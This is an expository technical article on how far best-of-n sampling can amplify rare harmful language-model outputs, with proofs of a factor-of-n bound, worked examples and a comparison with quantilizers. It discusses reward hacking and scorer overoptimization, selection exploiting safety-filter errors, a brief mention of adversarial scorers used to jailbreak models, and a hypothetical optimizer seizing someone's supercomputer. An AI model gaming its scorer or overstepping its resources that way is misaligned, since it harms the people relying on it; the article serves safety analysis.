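# The factor-of-n bound on how much best-of-n selection can amplify rare harmful outputs

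## What is best-of-n selection, and why ask how much it amplifies rare outputs?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program gives the model the same prompt n times, a scoring system grades the n answers, and the user receives the one with the highest grade. The method works with almost any model but takes n times the computation per answer. It can also make rare answers much more common. If the scoring system grades them highly, this applies to dangerous answers as well as excellent ones. The factor-of-n bound limits how much more likely any answer can become, even if the scoring system is badly wrong about what people want.

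### From probabilities to one returned answer

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible reply. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), like most technical work on best-of-n, begins with that definition. The model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Engineers call one run of this process a sample or a draw, and two draws from the same prompt will usually differ.

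A model with a fixed vocabulary gives some positive probability to every permitted finite sequence of tokens, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, though many of those sequences are so unlikely that no practical number of draws would produce one. Since a model can nearly always produce a given harmful text, it is more useful to ask how often it would do so than whether it can.

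The *base model* is the model the program samples, even if it has already been fine-tuned, though some writers use the term only for a model before any fine-tuning. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities this model gives to replies to one prompt. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines best-of-n selection as taking n independent draws from the base distribution and returning the one with the highest score. The *scorer* assigns the scores. It is often a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It can also be a set of software tests or another language model acting as a judge.

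*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses best-of-n selection in an ordinary setting. In one experiment, the model writes 16 candidate replies of up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt. A reward model scores each candidate, and the program returns the one with the highest score and discards the rest. Suppose the prompt asks for a short letter turning down a wedding invitation. Some drafts will be stiff, one may forget to congratulate the couple, and a few will be good. If the scores run from −0.8 to 2.3, the user sees only the draft that scored 2.3. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which draft is returned.

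In the 16-draft case, the experimenters sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. Such settings are part of the base distribution because they affect how likely each reply is to be drawn.

The answers that best-of-n returns for a given prompt have their own distribution, called the *selected distribution*. It is identical to the base distribution when n = 1 and moves further from it as n grows. Beirami and colleagues give a simple example in which a model produces output 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer ranks 1 higher. Best-of-n then returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 1/2^n, or 1 in 65,536 when n = 16.

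The *amplification factor* of an output is its probability after selection divided by its base probability. In the toy case, the factor for output 1 is just under 2, because its probability rises from a half to nearly one, and no probability can exceed one. The factor for output 0 is 1/32,768. A rare output's probability can grow by a much larger factor than output 1's, so the question about amplification is mostly about rare outputs.

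### When the scorer is wrong

Scorers are used because checking whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate takes careful human work. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the company therefore trained a model to predict the human verdict and optimized the prediction. Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how large n can get before selecting by a reward model's score stops improving the answers. Human labels cost too much for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then ran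 best-of-n with a smaller model as the scorer. As n grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse at auctions. The highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item, and the scorer tends to have overrated the top-scoring draft out of many. Under their assumptions, true quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to its high scores.

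The scorer errors that matter are those on the highest-scoring answers. Gui and colleagues calculate that with 64 draws, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of the base distribution by score, which the usual accuracy tests for reward models barely cover. Still, the damage they found in practice was modest. On public pools of 32 answers per prompt, quality seldom began to fall as n rose, and every case where it did was in code generation.

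That result is encouraging about average quality, but it is weak evidence about rare harm. One of their other pools held 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, or 128,000 in all. An answer that the model gives once in a million draws would most likely be missing even from a pool that large.

### A script that deletes the backups

Suppose an administrator asks a model for a script that frees disk space on a company's server. Nearly all the scripts the model would write clear out temporary files and old logs, but about one in a million also deletes the company's backups. A program draws 100 scripts from the model, runs each one on a test copy of the server, and scores it by how many gigabytes it frees. Backups are large, so a script that deletes them scores higher than any script that does not.

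The *harmful event*, E, is the set of all outputs that count as harmful in a given case. Here it contains every script that deletes the backups, whatever method the code uses. The *base probability*, p, is the probability that one draw from the base model falls in E. In this example, p is one in a million and n is 100. The loss of the backups is a *hidden cost*, meaning harm that an output causes but the scorer does not count.

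Hidden costs can enter when a scorer omits a requirement or assesses one incorrectly, and Wahi counts both as scorer error. The gigabyte count is an error of omission, and so is a test suite that checks a program's results but ignores its memory use. A judge that mistakes a stock phrase for valid reasoning makes the other kind of error. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt rewrite raised the judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. That case involved prompts rather than selection, but a best-of-n program with the same judge would also favor drafts that happened to contain the right words.

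Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze a version of the backup problem in which a safety filter discards the drafts it classifies as unsafe and a reward model ranks the rest. Some unsafe drafts get past the filter. Suppose these make up 1% of all draws and each of them outscores every safe draft. The user then receives an unsafe answer whenever the n draws include at least one of these, which happens about 63% of the time at n = 100 and about 99% of the time at n = 500. At n = 100, selection therefore amplifies the 1% rate by a factor of about 63.

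Wachi and colleagues prove that low average error in the filter and the reward model is not enough to solve this problem. They construct cases in which both models are arbitrarily accurate on average and selection still finds their remaining mistakes, because a mistake on a very rare output adds almost nothing to the average error. The number of draws needed is on the order of one divided by the probability of the mistake.

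Their scorer and the gigabyte count both rank the unsafe drafts above everything else. Many real scorers would do better, and some would rank the harmful script last, making it rarer than it was before selection. But a guarantee that depends on a good scorer is little use to someone who worries that the scorer is bad, so the worst case is the right one to look at.

### Searching everything, and choosing among n

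Much of the older writing on this danger is about a stronger kind of search, in which an agent considers every possible action and takes the one with the highest score. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers (agents that pick at random from the better-scoring part of a given distribution of actions), gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings under a goal that leaves out the damage of a crash. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a beginner's post, describes a system that must compute as many digits of pi as possible within a year. Its highest-scoring plan may include taking over somebody else's supercomputer. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers the extreme case, an unconstrained search across all possible future worlds, which would turn up some that pass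 every test the designers wrote down but are terrible to live in.

A search of that kind returns the harmful option if that option has the top score, however rare it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the general form of this argument, that a large and sufficiently rich space of options is bound to include some that work against the searcher's purposes.

Best-of-n uses the same scorer but searches far fewer replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different replies exactly 2,048 tokens long has more than 9,600 digits, and best-of-100 scores only one hundred replies. The base model samples those replies according to its own probabilities, and the scorer only chooses among them. The chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends, as Wahi notes, on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around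 the initial model.

If the base model in the backup example wrote the destructive script with probability 10^−300, an exhaustive search for the highest gigabyte count would still return it. Best-of-100 with the same scorer would practically never return it.

An analogy from *Embedded Agency* helps up to a point. Someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it will very likely be fine, while someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing among only bad ones. Best-of-n lies in between. With n = 100, a hundred apples are drawn at random from the heap, and a possibly incompetent judge chooses one of them. How bad that can be depends on how many rotten apples were in the heap, which the judge cannot change.

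### The size of the ceiling

For any prompt and scorer, best-of-n selection makes no output or set of outputs more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw from the base model. This is the factor-of-n bound, and it means that E has probability at most np after selection.

For the backup script, np is 100 times one in a million, or one in 10,000. Over a million such requests, a program that took a single draw each time would delete the backups about once, and one that ran best-of-100 would delete them at most about a hundred times. The gigabyte scorer comes very close to that maximum. A hundredfold increase matters, so the bound does not show that selection is harmless. But it holds for any scorer, and even one designed to pick scripts that delete the backups could not raise the probability above one in 10,000.

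How reassuring that figure is depends on n and p, and p is the more troublesome. The example stipulates a value for p, but a company that deploys a model usually doesn't have one, and a few hundred test draws without a harmful result are about equally likely whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty for quantilizers when it asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. Without p, the bound limits how many times more likely selection can make a harmful output, but not how likely that output is. In the case that Wachi and colleagues describe, p is 1% and n is 100, so np is already 1 and the bound rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

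The developer controls the other number, n, and has a reason to raise it, since more draws usually mean a higher score. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this choice as a trade-off between capability and safety: one draw reproduces the base model, and each further draw improves performance by moving away from it. For the backup script, the ceiling is one in 10,000 at n = 100 and one in 100 at n = 10,000. At a million draws the ceiling reaches 1, and selection with a scorer that counts only gigabytes would return the destructive script more often than not.

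## Why can selection not raise an output's probability by more than a factor of n?

A best-of-n program can only return a draft that the model has written. Over a million requests for the disk-cleaning script, best-of-100 draws 100 million scripts, of which about 100 delete the backups. The scorer cannot add to them, so at most about 100 of the million returned scripts delete the backups. The proof of the factor-of-n bound is the same count, expressed in probabilities.

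### The proof

For a given prompt, let E be any set of outputs and p its base probability. Then:

1. P(the returned output is in E) ≤ P(at least one of the n draws is in E)
2. P(at least one of the n draws is in E) ≤ P(draw 1 is in E) + … + P(draw n is in E)
3. P(draw 1 is in E) + … + P(draw n is in E) = p + … + p = np

Line 1 holds because the returned output is one of the drafts. Line 2 holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The sum counts a batch with two harmful drafts twice, so it can be larger than the true chance but not smaller. If E contains just one output, then by the same argument selection makes that output at most n times as likely.

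These lines don't use the scores, so the bound holds for any scorer, even one that compares all n drafts with each other before choosing. It also holds for every set of outputs E, including kinds of harm that no one has thought of yet. Because it holds for each prompt, it holds for the average over prompts. If a model writes a harmful reply to one request in a million across a company's traffic, best-of-100 returns one for at most one request in 10,000, however unevenly the risk is spread across the requests.

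The draws don't have to be independent, because line 2 uses only the chance that each draw, taken alone, lands in E. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) uses the same step to show that, for n variables with the same distribution, the probability that the largest exceeds a given level is at most n times the probability that a particular one does, however the variables depend on each other.

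Two artificial programs show how much dependence between drafts can matter below that limit. In one, a caching bug makes all 100 drafts copies of the first. Each draft alone still follows the base distribution, and the user gets a destructive script once in a million requests, the same rate as with a single draw.

Suppose a program spaces its draws evenly. It lays all possible scripts along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. It then picks a random point on the line and takes the script there, along with the scripts at the 99 other points spaced at steps of 0.01 from it, wrapping around at the end. Each point alone is uniformly random, so each draft alone follows the base distribution. But if the destructive scripts sit side by side on the line, no batch can contain two of them, and the probability that a batch contains one is exactly 1 in 10,000. With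 the gigabyte scorer, the probability after selection is then exactly np. Proving a limit lower than np therefore requires an assumption about how the draws depend on each other.

The bound requires only that each draw, taken alone, follows the base distribution. This fails if the program shows the model its earlier drafts and asks for something different, or if it abandons weak drafts halfway and branches from the promising ones. The bound still holds if the program stops early, as long as it never makes more than n draws, because the result is the same as if it had finished the batch and ignored the rest.

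### The exact ceiling for independent draws

Most best-of-n programs draw independently, so the union bound in line 2 can be replaced with an exact probability. All n draws miss E with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one lands in E with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A scorer that ranks everything in E above everything else selects an output in E with exactly this probability, and no scorer can exceed it.

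For the backup script, with p = 10^−6 and n = 100, the exact ceiling is 0.0000999951 and np is 0.0001, a difference of 0.005%. For the leaky safety filter, with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the exact ceiling is 63%, but np is 100%. The gap is larger here because np counts every harmful draft in a batch, while the program returns only one draft. A batch contains one harmful draft on average, but 37% of batches contain none and 26% contain two or more.

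That example is close to the worst case for the simple formula. Capped at 1, np overstates the exact ceiling by at most a factor of about 1.58, and it approaches that factor only when np is near 1. When np is small, it overstates the ceiling by a fraction of about np/2, so it is accurate enough for nearly every calculation about rare harm.

The 63% figure also depends on p being 1% for every prompt. If the model instead always misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, selection can't change whether it misbehaves on any given prompt, so the overall rate stays at 1%.

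### From the ceiling to the actual probability

The ceiling describes the worst case over all scorers. To find the effect of a particular scorer, we can separate the drawing of drafts from the choice among them, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) does for correct answers to problems. The same algebra works for harmful outputs. Let A(k) be the probability that the scorer picks a harmful draft when k of the n drafts are harmful. The probability of E after selection is then the sum, over k from 0 to n, of the probability of exactly k harmful drafts times A(k).

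If A(k) is 1 for every k ≥ 1, the sum equals the exact ceiling. If the scorer picks at random, A(k) is k/n and the sum is p. If the scorer returns a harmful draft only when all n drafts are harmful, A(k) is 0 for every k < n and the sum is p^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the probability after selection can be anywhere from 10^−200 to 63%, depending only on the scorer.

When harmful outputs are rare, only the term for batches with exactly one of them contributes much to the sum. Among the batches that contain any backup-deleting script, only about one in 20,000 contains more than one. The amplification factor is therefore almost exactly n times A(1), where A(1) is the chance that a lone destructive script is selected over 99 harmless ones. For the gigabyte scorer, that chance is close to 1 and the factor is close to 100. A scorer that selected the destructive script one time in ten would amplify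 it by a factor of about 10.

### The exact selected distribution

A draft's chance of being selected depends on how likely the other drafts are to outscore it. Beirami and colleagues calculate this chance exactly for independent draws, under the mild assumptions that no two outputs have the same score and that the number of possible outputs is finite. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The base probability of y is then F(y) − F⁻(y).

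All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. In some of those cases, every draw scores strictly lower than y, and that happens with probability F⁻(y)^n. In the cases that remain, y is among the drafts and nothing beats it, so the program returns it. Hence:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) gets the same result from the same two events. Beirami and colleagues prove it using a line from 0 to 1, like the one above, on which each output has a segment as long as its base probability. Here the segments are ordered by score from worst to best. One draw is a random point on the line, and best-of-n returns the output whose segment contains the rightmost of n random points. All n points fall to the left of position t with probability t^n.

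Selection can raise the probability of an output from p to at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. The curve t^n gets steeper toward the right, so a segment of length p gains most at the far right end, where it reaches this maximum. Beirami and colleagues use this bound in deriving their estimates of KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues use a model with three possible outputs as an example for a different purpose. From worst to best, the outputs have base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With n = 2, the formula gives 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19. With n = 10, it gives about 0.000006, 0.35 and 0.65. The middle output becomes more likely at n = 2 because the worst output is selected only if both draws produce it. It becomes less likely by n = 10 because most batches of ten contain the best output.

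Dividing the formula by the base probability of y, F(y) − F⁻(y), gives the amplification factor, which simplifies to F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1). This sum has n terms, none larger than 1, so it cannot exceed n. This is a second proof of the factor-of-n bound, but it applies only to independent draws. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this argument in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* and show that it still works when scores tie and the program picks at random among the tied drafts.

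Ties matter in practice because many scorers are coarse. Suppose the scorer only checks whether a script passes a test suite, and a tenth of the model's scripts pass. For every passing script, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.9, so the amplification factor at n = 100 is (1 − 0.9^100)/0.1, or almost exactly 10. The probability of a backup-deleting script that passes the tests rises from one in a million to about one in 100,000, and drawing 1,000 scripts instead of 100 would barely raise it further. In general, when outputs share the top score, selection can multiply each one's probability by at most one divided by the share of draws that get that score. If only one script in a thousand passes, the factor at n = 100 is about 95, close to the bound of 100. A finely graded scorer has no such cap below n.

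### Amplification by score quantile

When replies are long, each one is so improbable that F and F⁻ are practically equal. Their common value u, the *score quantile* of the output, is the share of base-model draws that the output outscores. All n terms of the sum are then about u^(n−1), so the amplification factor is about n·u^(n−1).

In *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out that this is the classic formula for the maximum of n continuous variables. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the general continuous case. The formula has a factor of n because the output can turn up in any of the n draws, and a factor of u^(n−1) because it then has to beat each of the other n − 1, with chance u each time. For a lone harmful draft, u^(n−1) is the quantity A(1) from above.

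The approximation fails for prompts with one dominant answer. If a model gives the same reply to "What is the capital of France?" 80% of the time, selection cannot make that reply more than 1.25 times as likely. The approximation is very accurate for prompts that ask for a script or a letter.

Here are the factors it gives for three values of n:

| Score quantile of the output | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
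|---|---|---|---|
| the very top | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 | 90.6 | 368 |
| 0.99 | 13.8 | 37 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 0.62 | less than 10^−19 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.003 | less than 10^−42 |

Selection makes an output more likely only if n·u^(n−1) is greater than 1, meaning its quantile u is above n^(−1/(n−1)). For n = 100 the threshold is 0.955, so only the top 4.5% of the base distribution gains probability, and 99% of what best-of-100 returns comes from that part. For n = 1,000 only the top 0.7% gains. An output at quantile 0.9 scores higher than nine out of ten drafts, but about ten drafts in a batch of 100 will usually beat it, so best-of-100 makes it about 340 times rarer.

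The bound rises in proportion to n, but the row for 0.99 shows that the factor for an output just short of the top rises only until n is near 1/(1 − u), here about 100, and then falls toward zero. An output's factor keeps rising with n only if practically nothing outranks it.

Unlike the factor-of-n bound, all of this depends on the draws being independent. *Sharp Anti-Concentration Inequalities for Extremum Statistics via Copulas* (2025) derives the highest and lowest probabilities that the maximum of n identically distributed variables can have of falling in a narrow range when the variables may depend on each other in any way. Depending on the joint distribution, the maximum can be concentrated in that range or never fall in it.

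An output at quantile 0.5 with a base probability of 0.001 has practically no chance of being selected from 100 independent draws. But if the draws are dependent, a tenth of all batches could contain that output together with 99 worse ones, while each draw taken alone still follows the base distribution. Best-of-100 then returns the output 10% of the time, which is the full factor of 100 that the bound allows. I would not expect a real program to do this by accident, but any method that deliberately makes the draws differ from each other introduces dependence, and then only the bound is safe to use.

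### Where the scorer puts the harm

Selection therefore amplifies harmful outputs by the full factor of n only if they are at the very top of the ranking. At n = 100, it amplifies an output at quantile 0.999 by a factor of about 90, and one at quantile 0.99 by about 37.

An attacker who wants the harmful output can choose a scorer that ranks it highest. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can jailbreak a model, or get it to produce what its training was meant to prevent. Such a scorer reaches the exact ceiling, but the attacker still has to draw enough samples. An output with a base probability of one in a million needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of appearing at least once. An attacker who can also rewrite the prompt may do much better, because each prompt has its own base distribution and the factor of n applies only to the one in use.

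A scorer can have the same effect without anyone intending it, if whatever makes an output harmful also raises its score. The gigabyte count is one example, and a synthetic test by Schweisthal and colleagues shows a milder version. Their model has 24 possible outputs. Sixteen are good, with success rates of roughly 55% to 85%, and eight are bad, with success rates of roughly 5% to 25%. The bad outputs together have 4% of the base probability. In the default setting, the scorer overrates each bad output by 0.65, which lifts two of them above every good output.

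Those two have a combined base probability of 1%. By the formula for the selected distribution, best-of-8 returns one of them 7.7% of the time, just under the bound of np = 8%, and best-of-256 returns one 92% of the time. The other six get the same 0.65, but each still has at least one good output above it. Their combined probability rises from 3% to about 4.6% at n = 8, then falls below one in a hundred million at n = 256. The same scoring error can therefore make one bad output many times more likely and nearly eliminate another, depending on whether anything harmless scores higher.

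Real reward models show traces of the same problem. Schweisthal and colleagues took 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from three language models and scored them with an openly available reward model. As n grew, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, while the share that were correct peaked and then fell. That can only happen if wrong answers are more common at the very top of the reward model's ranking than slightly below it. These were ordinary mistakes, not rare catastrophes, so the result doesn't show that dangerous outputs also collect at the top.

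A scorer can suppress harm without being good at recognizing it. If it puts harmful outputs in the middle of the ranking, at quantile 0.5, best-of-100 makes them more than 10^27 times rarer. If it puts all of them at the bottom, the probability of E drops from p to p^n, as Sessa and colleagues note for the single worst output. A scorer that ignores backups but gives short scripts higher scores would still suppress destructive scripts, as long as they are not the shortest. But harmful outputs don't rank in the middle when the harm itself raises their score.

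Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a model trained to imitate best-of-n should be less prone to reward hacking than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, in part because best-of-n uses only how the samples rank. Using only the ranking helps against extreme scores, but not when the ranking is wrong at the top, which is the case that matters here.

A developer can estimate the amplification factor for a particular harmful output without knowing its base probability. Schweisthal and colleagues do this by checking how many fresh samples from the model score below that output. For example, a developer could write a backup-deleting script by hand, score it, and compare it with 1,000 scripts from the model. If it outscores all of them, its quantile is above 0.997 with 95% confidence, and its amplification factor at n = 100 is between about 74 and 100. If 50 of the 1,000 outscore it,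 the factor is around 0.6, so selection makes that script slightly rarer. This method covers only the harmful outputs that somebody thought to write down, and a different script in E might score higher.

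## How does best-of-n compare with a quantilizer?

Best-of-n amplifies each output by a different factor, depending on its rank. A quantilizer applies the same factor to every output in the top slice of the ranking and never returns anything below it. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that search for the highest-scoring action.

A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then samples one of them in proportion to those probabilities. For the disk-cleaning task, a 0.01-quantilizer would return a script much like the model's others, but always from the top 1% by gigabytes freed. Because the kept probabilities are scaled up from a total of q to a total of 1, each kept output becomes 1/q times as likely, here 100 times, except that an output straddling the cutoff gets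 only the probability that remains.

In the earlier three-output model, the worst, middle and best outputs have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A 0.5-quantilizer returns them with probabilities 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Best-of-2, which also amplifies any output's probability by at most a factor of 2, returns them with probabilities 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19.

A quantilizer's bound depends on picking at random from the top-scoring outputs. A program that always returned the output at the 95th percentile would have no such bound. If the base model writes that exact output once in 10^200 draws, the program multiplies its probability by 10^200. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds the same flaw in methods that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations, because they too can settle on a single action. Best-of-n can take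 the top draft every time and still obey its bound because the drafts are random.

In MIRI's example, the base distribution weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Best-of-n uses a language model's output distribution instead, which may be less safe.

### The bound on expected cost

Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of one draw from the base distribution, provided that no output has a negative cost. The limit is therefore 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

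The proof takes one step. Expected cost is a sum over outputs, and each term is the output's probability times its cost. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, no term does either, so neither does the sum. The argument uses nothing about quantilizers except the limit on their amplification factors, so it carries over to best-of-n with n in place of 1/q. If P(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns output y, and C(y) is the hidden cost of y:

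expected cost after selection = Σ P(y)·C(y) ≤ Σ n·base(y)·C(y) = n × expected cost of one draw

Suppose losing the backups costs the company $2 million. At one script in a million, that averages $2 per draw. If one script in a thousand also deletes a log that takes $50 of staff time to restore, that adds 5 cents. The expected hidden cost is then $2.05 for a single draw and at most $205 for best-of-100, whatever the scorer prefers.

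The bound on the probability of E requires deciding which outputs count as harmful. The cost version avoids that decision because it counts each harm in proportion to its size. The earlier bound is the special case in which outputs in E cost 1 and all others cost 0.

The two versions are equivalent. If a strategy amplifies some output by more than 1/q, an adversary can choose a cost function that puts all the cost on that output, which makes the strategy's expected cost more than 1/q times the base model's. So a strategy's largest amplification factor equals the largest possible ratio of its expected cost to the base model's when the cost function is unknown.

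### The highest score for a given limit

By Taylor's optimality theorem, if a strategy never amplifies any output by more than a factor of 1/q, its expected score is no higher than the q-quantilizer's.

The limit caps each output's probability at 1/q times its base probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The highest average score comes from giving the top-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1. That happens when these outputs' base probabilities sum to q, so they are the slice the quantilizer samples from. Any other distribution puts some probability on an output while a better-scoring one is below its maximum, and moving that probability to the better-scoring output raises the average.

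*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* derives the quantilizer in another way. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty proportional to the logarithm of its largest amplification factor is a quantilizer, and the strength of the penalty helps determine q.

Best-of-n never amplifies an output by more than n, so by the theorem the 1/n-quantilizer scores at least as well. With finely graded scores, the quantilizer's output is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top 1/n of the ranking, so its average score quantile is the midpoint of that slice, 1 − 1/(2n). The average for best-of-n is n/(n+1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this figure as a win rate, the chance that the returned answer scores at least as high as a fresh draw from the base model.

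For n = 10, the selected output's average quantile is 0.95 with the 0.1-quantilizer and 0.91 with best-of-10. If the model's scripts free anywhere from 0 to 50 gigabytes with equal probability, the quantilizer averages 47.5 gigabytes and best-of-10 averages about 45.5. Best-of-10 averages less because all ten drafts miss the top tenth of the ranking 35% of the time, and it then has to return a worse script.

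A quantilizer can match the average quantile of best-of-n while amplifying no output's probability by more than a factor of (n+1)/2, which is 5.5 for best-of-10 and 50.5 for best-of-100. Best-of-n can amplify by up to a factor of n, so its worst-case amplification is nearly twice what its average quantile requires. This factor of two is small next to the uncertainty about p, which can span several orders of magnitude.

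The limit applies to useful outputs as well as harmful ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a model that imitates how a person fills in a Sudoku grid but can't solve the puzzle that way. If it completes one grid in 10,000 correctly, neither a 0.01-quantilizer nor best-of-100 can return a correct grid more than 1% of the time, even with a perfect checker as the scorer.

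The factor-of-n bound also guarantees a minimum average quality. If the scorer overrates a single draw by k on average, counting draws it doesn't overrate as zero, then it overrates the answer that best-of-n returns by at most nk on average. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.01. The true quality of best-of-n's answers then averages at least n/(n+1) − 0.01n. This minimum is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.81 for n = 9, and falls just below zero at n = 100. Best-of-n with a real scorer may do far better at n = 100, but a small average error in the scorer doesn't ensure it.

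### Choosing at random among the top k of m drafts

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. An exact quantilizer requires, for every prompt, the score that marks the top fraction q of the model's output distribution. A program can approximate one without that score by drawing m outputs and returning one of the k highest-scoring at random. Best-of-n is the case with m = n and k = 1.

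This procedure amplifies no output's probability by more than a factor of m/k. The expected number of copies of a given output among the m drafts is m times its base probability. The program returns each copy with probability 1/k if it is in the top k and 0 otherwise, so the output's probability of being the final answer is at most m/k times its base probability. As with best-of-n, the argument holds for any scorer and doesn't require independent draws.

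The table compares three procedures that all have a limit of 10. It assumes independent draws and finely graded scores.

| Score quantile of the output | Best-of-10 | Random among top 10 of 100 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the very top | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Average quantile of the returned output | 0.909 | 0.946 | 0.950 |

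With 100 drafts, the program behaves almost like the exact quantilizer. The table also shows that a quantilizer isn't safer than best-of-n for every kind of harm. At quantile 0.95, it amplifies a harmful output by a factor of 10, while best-of-10 amplifies the same output by a factor of 6.3. Best-of-10 is worse for harmful outputs that rank somewhat lower, because it can return them and the quantilizer never does. If the harmful output ranks at the very top, as it does with the gigabyte scorer, both methods amplify it equally.

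The main advantage of the top-k procedure is that it separates the number of drafts from the amplification factor, while in best-of-n one number controls both. Suppose a developer already generates 100 scripts per request. Returning the best one can make a backup-deleting script 100 times as likely, while picking at random among the best ten can make it at most 10 times as likely. With Wachi and colleagues' leaky safety filter, a random pick from the top ten of 100 drafts returns an unsafe answer 10% of the time, against 63% for best-of-100. The random pick has a lower average quantile, 0.946 instead of 0.990.

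Extra drafts help much less if the developer instead fixes the limit on amplification. Best-of-10 has an average quantile of 0.909, and no procedure with a limit of 10 can exceed 0.950. The developer could also use extra drafts to lower the limit. A random pick among the top 17 of 100 drafts has about the same average quantile as best-of-10, with a limit of 5.9. That cuts the worst-case amplification by about 40% but takes ten times the computation, which few deployments would accept for ordinary requests.

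A program could also imitate a quantilizer by estimating the threshold score from a first batch of drafts and then drawing until a new draft beats it. If the first batch has 1,000 drafts and the threshold is the 100th highest score, the largest amplification factor is about 10.1. But if the program draws ten drafts and then continues until a new draft beats the best of them, the factor can be far larger than 10, because the best of ten sometimes scores so high that only very rare outputs can beat it. An output that has a base probability of one in a million and outscores all others becomes more than 100 times as likely. The factor-of-n bound doesn't apply to this program because it has no fixed maximum number of draws.

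Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also separate the number of drafts from the distance to the base model. Their variant of best-of-n penalizes the amount of probability by which the selected distribution exceeds M times the base distribution, for a chosen M. They measure performance by how often the selected answer beats a draw from the base model. If the scorer usually agrees with the true ranking on pairs of typical answers, the variant's performance doesn't decay as the number of drafts grows. They also prove that plain best-of-n is optimal by the same measure if n is well chosen, so the variant mainly protects against choosing n too large.

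Choosing at random among the high-scoring drafts helps most when only a minority of them are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent in an environment where some states report false rewards. The agent quantilizes by choosing at random among the states with high reported reward. If 5 of 100 such states are corrupt, a uniform choice lands in a corrupt one 5% of the time. An agent that always picks the state with the highest reported reward may end up in a corrupt one every time, because a false reward can be larger than any genuine one. The quantilizing agent collects less reported reward, but often more true reward. If nearly all the high-scoring states were corrupt, randomizing among them would help little.

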